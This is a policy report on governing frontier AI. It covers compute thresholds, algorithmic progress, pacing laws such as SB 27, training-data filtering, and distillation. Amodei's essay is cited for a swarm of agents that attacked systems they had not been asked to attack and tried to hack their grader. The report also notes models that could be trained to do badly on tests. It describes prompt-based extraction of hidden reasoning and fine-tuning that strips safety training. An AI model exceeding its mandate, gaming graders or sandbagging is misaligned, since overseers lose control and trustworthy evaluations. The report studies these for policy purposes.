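Both functions improve over time. The same performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the same investment buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which described them for methods that learn from fewer examples.

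The cost of achieving a given result can fall faster than the compute it requires, because chips get cheaper too. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4-fold a year. Combined with threefold yearly gains from algorithms, that makes a given result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. At this rate, matching a 10^26 FLOP run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $4 million after two years and a little over $200,000 after four.

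Suppose three developers have fixed budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to develop with today's methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the largest developer reaches the ability after one year, the middle one after 3.1 years and the smallest after 5.2. When the middle developer reaches it, the largest can do what would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and may have found new dangers that the others won't reach for years.

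A compute control can delay the spread of an ability, but it can't prevent it while methods keep improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, cutting a follower's compute to a tenth delays that follower by about 2.1 years, or less if its compute is also growing. Export controls restrict only the followers, so a government that relies on them still has to watch its own largest developers, whose models will be the first to help with a new kind of attack or to resist human control.

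Pilz and colleagues similarly expect oversight of the largest compute users to address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and want governments to use the time before an ability spreads. Leading developers could share their evaluation findings and use their stronger models for defence, for instance to repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, attackers may have such a large advantage that a better model would give defenders little help. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such abilities before they appear.

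The interval could be longer or shorter than the model implies. Leaders have usually increased their spending faster than everyone else and may keep their best methods secret, which lengthens it. But a leader can end the interval at once by publishing its model's weights. Followers can also catch up when an ability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left leaders little room to improve, and followers caught up. Similarly, a criminal who wants help with a known pathogen only needs a model that is good enough for that task, however far ahead the leader is.

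### Whether thresholds should rise, fall or follow the frontier

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose it equals the largest training run in the year the law passes. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, after two years the threshold will be about a twentieth of the largest run and will cover many models that are no longer exceptional. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a model trained with compute just below the threshold will by then be as good as one that would have needed nine times as much compute when the law passed.

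Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the most advanced developers. It keeps the list of regulated models short and spares companies that are repeating what others did years earlier. Lawmakers could tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a steep rise in the number of models above fixed thresholds, but a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028 above a threshold defined relative to the largest run. A regulator would have to learn the size of that run and announce the new threshold in advance, so that developers knew before they began training whether their models would be covered.

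To keep a particular ability from spreading, the threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed for that ability. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to become 10^25 after about two years and 10^24 after about four, while the number of people who could afford such runs kept growing. Each cut would burden more harmless developers, and eventually the rule would cover equipment too common to monitor. A falling threshold is therefore a temporary measure, and it should come with a plan for when enforcement is no longer practical.

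These aims call for separate thresholds. Evaluation and security duties could apply near the frontier and move with it. A lower threshold for simple registration could stay fixed, or fall if tests showed that smaller models had become dangerous. California and New York wrote a fixed threshold into their statutes and will probably have to revisit it, whereas the European Commission can adjust its own.

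Regulators could also limit the result of training instead of the compute used. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan as a promise by each company not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a set milestone. A limit on loss doesn't loosen when pretraining becomes more efficient, because the developer reaches the same limit with less compute.

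A cap on pretraining loss would still loosen as post-training improved. Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. The estimate comes from 19 models over 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure it would hold if developers put all their effort into post-training. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's objections, says a cap would give developers a reason to do that. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

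Developers could also game a loss limit. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. Compute is much harder to fake, so a threshold based on operations is still the better trigger for reporting a run. A loss measurement on a test set that the regulator keeps secret could then help show how far the methods behind that run have advanced.

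## Restricting algorithms and the pace of AI research

Limits on compute become less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a government that relies on them has a reason to restrict algorithms too. But algorithms would be much harder to control than chips. Training methods can be copied for free, and many can be explained in a few pages. Developers also borrow heavily from each other. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations used in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek invented. This probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work.

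Methods also spread when engineers move to rival companies, bringing years of experience of what works and, just as usefully, what doesn't. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Even a well-kept secret may not last, because other researchers can find the same idea, and knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1 to reason at length, but four months after o1's release, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way, and published the training method.

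Restrictions might still slow the spread of existing methods, or the rate at which researchers find new ones.

### Secrecy and protection against theft

Leading developers already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. They may still spend too little on security, because if a foreign intelligence service steals a model, the company loses some of its advantage over competitors, but the public bears the damage from whatever the thieves do with it. This is a good argument for requiring security by law, as the EU has done for the largest models.

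Model weights are easier to protect than training methods, mainly because the files are so large. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy the 758 gigabytes of K2-Horizon's largest version in about an hour and 40 minutes. If the developer limits all traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same theft takes about 70 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice. An insider with a portable drive can get around a network limit, so the developer also has to control who can reach the machines. These measures do little to protect a training method that an employee can memorise.

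*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave better protection of its weights as one reason for postponing pretraining of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Constantin also reports that Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of the flaws and that the company now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted clusters. The number of repairs is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain, but it suggests that a leading developer's defences had many gaps until recently.

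China is trying to protect its methods by law. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

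The exemption is sensible, because a ministry cannot recall a published paper. But it covers much of what foreigners would want, since developers such as DeepSeek publish both their weights and their methods. The controls would matter far more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work. Similarly, the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models, but not published weights.

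Secrecy has drawbacks for safety as well as for science. Outside researchers can't check a method they have never seen, and many of them depend on open models for their experiments. Governments also lose information they need to judge how fast algorithms are improving. A developer could show its methods to a regulator while keeping them from competitors, but sharing them with more people makes a leak more likely.

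### Limiting the compute that research needs

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examined this by working out how much compute past discoveries had taken.

The study covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain K2-Horizon.

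Nine of the innovations took almost no operations to develop. They are faster ways to do the same calculations, so their inventors didn't need to train whole models to check the results. Some still required a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap on total operations would not have stopped that research, but a cap on the speed of a laboratory's hardware might have.

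Even very tight caps of either type would have left much of the research possible. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Eight H100s is half the size of the clusters that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Export controls are also unlikely to do so, since rival states probably already have enough chips for this type of research.

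The result is rough. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. Many papers also test an idea only on small models, so the compute others later use to test it at full size isn't counted. Both omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. But researchers under a cap would find ways to use less, for example by running smaller experiments and abandoning unpromising ones sooner. The study also leaves out post-training and everything that closed developers invented and kept secret.

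A bigger problem is that the study counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could represent much more or much less than half of the progress. The transformer is probably the most valuable innovation on the list, and its inventors could have found it under a very tight compute cap. But Gundlach and colleagues showed that most of its advantage appears only in large training runs, so researchers limited to eight H100s might have had the idea without learning how good it was.

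Research is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute to develop, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year, while the computing speed a dollar buys rose only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. A cap below that level might slow progress, although researchers may be using more compute partly because more is available to them.

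The study dates from July 2025, and AI systems have since taken over a growing share of AI research. These systems need chips to run, so a cap on research compute would now limit how many of them can do research as well as the size of their experiments. Such a cap is therefore more powerful than Barnett's figures suggest.

### Waiting periods for new models

Full recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that this has not happened yet, but that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, which has assessed Anthropic from the inside, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

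These developments have produced calls from inside the industry for a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in August 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories wanted governments to support the development of tools to "pace" automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

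Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they hadn't been asked to attack, then tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

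His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a federal law. One provision would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Another would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment and may lengthen. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

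A waiting period adds a fixed delay to each generation of models. A 60-day wait would make a 180-day generation at most a third longer, but it could triple the length of a generation that automated research had cut to 30 days. The rule would therefore slow progress only a little at an ordinary pace and much more if progress began to accelerate sharply, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

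The real delay would be shorter than this arithmetic suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how automated research could accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The model's dates are highly speculative, but the explanation for the short delay is more robust: the AI model researchers can use is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for. The waiting period alone is therefore unlikely to provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

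Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment inadequate. If Anthropic goes through six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 84 days. Häggström would rather stop, and compares the plan to driving slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would sacrifice great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

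A company that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 60-day wait could use up much of a company's lead. That helps explain why Anthropic chose a much shorter wait for itself than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

Even a short wait gives testers time to examine a model before it starts writing code for its successor. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on, and the flaw might be harder to find in the next generation, so fourteen days of serious testing would be worthwhile even if the wait barely slowed research.

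The rule would be hard to enforce because safety research and capability research overlap. A model that repairs faulty training code makes the next model both more reliable and more capable. Someone would have to decide which uses are allowed, and an outsider could check compliance only by looking at what employees ask the model to do. This is one reason Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside the companies.

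### California's SB 27

California may act before Congress. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. SB 11, introduced the same day, would impose an outright moratorium.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains how Becker's bill would restrict frontier AI research and development. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. From 1 April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for that research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait for a set period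 after the last change to a frontier model's weights before using the model to automate frontier research, or using its output to make material improvements to training methods. During the wait, they could still test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

Because the cap is a percentage of a company's total compute, the amount of research compute it allows rises as the company grows. If a developer uses 60 per cent of its compute for research and the law allows 30 per cent, its research compute falls by half. If its total compute then doubles in a year, its research compute returns to the old level, and the state would have to lower the percentage to keep slowing it down. The bill partly allows for this, since from July 2027 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could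 limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

The exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is a serious gap. A developer could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research immediately. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are improving fast enough for such a model to beat the larger but older models still available under a delay of several months. This would require very fast progress, because if the older model took 10^26 FLOP to train and efficiency triples each year, a model under 10^25 FLOP would need about two years to catch up. It could catch up much sooner if the developer built it specifically for AI research, or if AI has already greatly sped up the search for better algorithms.

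Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. This would be fairly simple for the compute cap, since work with small models uses chips like any other research, but harder for the waiting period, because laboratories constantly train small models for routine jobs such as filtering data. A rule based on how well a model does AI research would work better, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

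Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, but independent verification would become compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit. Each developer could choose how to count operations, and would prefer the method that makes its research share look smallest. It could also leave some of the work to start-ups that use its models, since they would face neither the cap nor the wait. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

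Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Even so, they hope for a delay of at most "a year or so", which they call quite optimistic. They also think AI could surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, so limits that begin in April might come too late.

Critics of AI regulation often accuse large developers of wanting rules that keep out competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, which puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for a start-up spending far less than $1 billion, but a weaker one for a well-funded challenger with few customers, because compute that serves customers counts towards a developer's total. A company with a popular chatbot could therefore do much more research under the same percentage limit than a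 laboratory with little to sell.

A slowdown could also shield leading AI developers from competition with each other. In his September essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In most industries, competitors who agreed to slow down would risk breaking competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Legislators can reduce this danger by setting the limits themselves and publishing their reasons, instead of approving whatever the companies negotiate.

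A state law also can't restrain developers in China, and a future federal law might override it. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and would let states regulate frontier models as they see fit.

### Banning some research

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Methods for training a single model across many small, distant sites, for example, would make verification harder by letting a developer avoid the large clusters that inspectors look for.

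Barnett's results help explain why MIRI wants a research ban as well as a limit on compute. If half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, inspectors who only counted chips would miss much research. For this reason, Barnett suggests combining compute caps with legal restrictions.

A ban could slow research even if some people evaded it. Most AI researchers work for companies and universities that generally obey the law, and a ban would cut off their funding, publications and recruitment. A few people who continued in secret would have fewer colleagues to learn from and would struggle to test their methods in large training runs. A secret government programme would have fewer of these problems, so each country would need some assurance that the others weren't running one.

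That assurance would be hard to get. Inspectors can count chips, but to find out what researchers are working on they would have to interview them, read their code and rely on whistleblowers. Each method could expose trade secrets to a foreign power. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak sensitive information, and that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

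The law would also have to define which research it forbids. FlashAttention, one of the innovations Barnett studied, is a faster way for a transformer to do the same calculations. It makes frontier training cheaper, but it also helps a hospital run a small model on its own computers. A narrow definition would miss many important discoveries, and broadening it to cover them would stop a large part of ordinary computer science.

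In the United States, such a ban would probably face a challenge on free-speech grounds. In Junger v. Daley, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not decide whether the government's encryption export rules were lawful, so a serious enough danger might still justify some limits.

Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent for restricting ideas. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out independently. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on AI algorithms would have to restrain far more people,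 because thousands of engineers use and improve these methods daily. Waiting periods and caps on research compute raise fewer free-speech problems, because they restrict what a company does with its models and chips but leave its employees free to publish.

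## Restricting training data

Training data, like algorithms, is easy to copy and hard to withhold. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) adds that developers can increasingly generate their own data. A government has a better chance of controlling specific kinds of data, such as measurements of dangerous viruses or the outputs of a leading closed model, because few organisations can supply it.

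### Plentiful data and scarce data

K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. If a government had withheld a million books of 100,000 tokens each, the K2 Team would have lost less than 1 per cent of that. It could also have replaced them with synthetic text, since its pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data may undermine compute governance as well as data governance. For instance, a threshold that counts only pretraining compute misses the compute a developer spends on generating text.

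Scarce data has an owner who can refuse to supply it. Developers pay doctors, programmers and scientists to write hard problems and mark answers, and keep the results on private servers. Detailed experimental data on dangerous viruses comes from a few laboratories. Such data can have an effect far out of proportion to its volume, as in the thousandfold gain that Goemans and colleagues cite.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules about data will outlast rules about model size, because the largest models aren't the only dangerous ones. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that small models can match larger ones after training on sufficiently specific data. It accepts that data is hard to police in general, but argues that governments can police the data used in large training runs, because inspectors can detect the compute those runs need. This would work for frontier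 developers, but not for someone who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand documents, which is the case where specific data makes the most difference.

Hausenloy and colleagues survey 15 policies for the companies and people who produce, collect, sell and train on data, and concentrate on five. One is the "canary token", a unique string of characters that an author or database hides in its files. If a model can later complete the string, its developer probably trained it on those files. A developer that wants to conceal this can search for such strings and delete them, so canaries are better at detecting careless use of data than deliberate theft.

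They also want developers and data vendors to report on their datasets. As *The Conscience Fallacy* notes, the EU already makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, and China requires them to use lawful sources. A regulator can learn from a summary that a developer used scientific papers, but probably not whether a few hundred of them explain how to make a virus more transmissible.

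Another proposal would make data vendors check who their customers are, as cloud companies might check who rents large numbers of chips. This suits expert data because a vendor already has a contract with each buyer and can ask why an unknown company wants thousands of worked problems in virology. Hausenloy and colleagues also recommend better security for datasets and for the programs that generate synthetic data. Their remaining proposal, filtering, has the most experimental evidence.

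### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, which is why researchers could undo Llama 2 Chat's safety training for $200. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never learned this knowledge would be harder to tamper with.

The filter was meant to remove text about topics such as dual-use virology, bioweapons and the genetic engineering of viruses. A language model first extracted a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these topics. A simple program then searched every training document for the terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove.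 It was trained for this on about 198,000 labelled documents, including harmless biology. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. One model trained on all of this data. For another, they filtered the data with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4 per cent of the web documents and 9.4 per cent of the later ones. For a third, they used the same filtered web text but also checked the later documents with the small language model, and so kept nearly half of those that the keyword list had flagged. They repeated some of the remaining text in the filtered datasets so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

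O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. The questions are proxies, since publishing real instructions would be dangerous. Many were also easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, they didn't show the model the choices together, but compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

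On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics, lowered scores slightly further. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

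The main advantage of filtering was that it resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Afterwards, the filtered models still knew less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered model, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to defeat circuit breaking, but it restored none of the knowledge that filtering had removed. This matters because businesses routinely fine-tune open models for harmless reasons.

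An attack of 10,000 steps is still small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it can probably run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would struggle most to get good data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting genuinely dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Filtering is therefore more useful if hazardous data is also hard to obtain.

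Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. An AI agent with web access could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in this case, because a person who can search the web could find them too. But a strong model could also explain a paper that its user wouldn't have understood alone. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

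Filtering also does not reliably change how a model behaves. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a virus and that these come from a small set of documents, whereas it can learn rudeness or obedience from almost any part of its training data. A legislator worried about loss of control should therefore expect much less from filtering than one worried about pathogens.

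How well the result applies to frontier models is also uncertain. By the usual formula, each of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly a ninetieth of the figure for K2-Horizon's largest model. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, or make better use of the few documents the filter missed. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they tested the result. A government that wants to rely on filtering could start by requiring developers to disclose this.

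Developers of closed models can also limit how much filtering hinders honest users. Vaccine researchers, for example, need some of the knowledge that a filter removes. A company could connect its filtered model to a database of that material for customers whose identity it has verified. With an open-weight model, nobody controls who connects the model to such a database.

### Restricting access to biological data

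Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They can propose new proteins or predict how a mutation will affect a virus. Filtering text doesn't limit what these models learn, so biosecurity researchers have proposed controlling the sequence data used to train them.

The proposals divide biological data into tiers, similar to the biosafety levels that set the precautions a laboratory must take. Most data would stay open. For a middle tier, users might have to register and prove who they are. The strictest tier would cover results that link changes in a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads, how it evades immunity or how severe a disease it causes. Approved researchers might analyse these results on a secure computer but not download them. The narrow scope matters because a rule covering every virus sequence would burden a huge number of people and add little protection.

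Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, offers some evidence that withholding data works. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The model was poor at predicting such sequences, and little better than chance at predicting the effects of mutations in the proteins of human viruses. It still performed well on many other biological tasks. But other researchers restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on the genomes of viruses that infect people, which they could do because both the model's weights and those genomes are freely available.

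Access controls would therefore be most effective for data that laboratories haven't yet published. Public databases already hold vast numbers of virus genomes, and a government can't recall the copies. Experiments that measure the effects of thousands of mutations are newer and more expensive, and their results are probably more useful to someone designing a pathogen. A funder could make controlled access to the results a condition of paying for the experiments.

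The same data helps scientists design vaccines and recognise dangerous variants early, so a slow approval process could do harm during an outbreak. Researchers in poorer countries might find it hardest to satisfy the checks. GISAID, the main database for influenza and coronavirus genomes, already requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. Scientists used it heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic, although some complained that it suspended accounts without good reason. Registration seems to impose a small enough burden that modest evidence would justify it. The strictest tier needs a quick appeals process and an exception for emergencies.

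### Training on a rival's answers

The output of the best closed models is scarce in a different way, because the company that owns the model produces it on request. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to predict them token by token. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

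A model's reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller because it shows how to reach an answer. Partly for this reason, OpenAI keeps its models' full reasoning hidden. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained test models on coding and security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. Distillers therefore try to get a model to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that could have led to them.

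In that February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

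The reported numbers have grown since then. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, relays Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June 2026. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models that month. According to its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated conversations until the models reproduced their hidden reasoning, without breaking into OpenAI's systems.

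The US government took the companies' side. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data the company took.

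### How companies and Washington responded

Companies first tried to recognise distillers by their behaviour. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious, even if a single request to analyse some data looks innocent. The three agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, since distillers spread their requests over many services.

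The agencies also recommend that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, to make the data less useful for training. This could work well against a real distiller, who might not notice the damage until after training. But if a company wrongly suspects an honest business, that business gets worse answers without knowing why. A company that does this should at least measure how often it makes that mistake.

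By autumn 2026 companies were also changing what their models reveal. OpenAI now scans the instructions its models send to other software for hidden reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, its system discards the reasoning that followed. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also restricts changes to a conversation's history, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic estimates, on early evidence, that its new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

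These figures come from the companies and may not include distillation they haven't noticed. Distillation may also work with less data. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences look effective only because testers don't train the copied model further. Distillers can also avoid the companies' systems by buying records of other people's conversations with them. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks.

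Hiding the reasoning also has a safety drawback. O'Shei objects that customers pay for those tokens and need them to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, ideally before it deletes something important. A company could let verified customers or outside evaluators see the reasoning, but any of them could then leak it.

The US government did less about distillation than its warnings might suggest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recounts that the White House published a memo on distillation and a House committee unanimously approved a bill. In mid-October, Zhou found that the government had neither blacklisted a Chinese company for distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. In November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Diplomacy was probably part of the reason, as it was when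 the White House held off blacklisting DeepSeek ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Collins's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to restrict its models.

Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such distillation is illegal. At present it is mostly a breach of the companies' terms of use, which are hard to enforce against a foreign developer using false names. Copyright offers little help, because American law protects only works with a human author. A new law would have to protect academics who study a model's answers and businesses that train small models on output they have paid for. The use of fraudulent accounts is the clearest basis for distinguishing illegal distillation from these legitimate uses.

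### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

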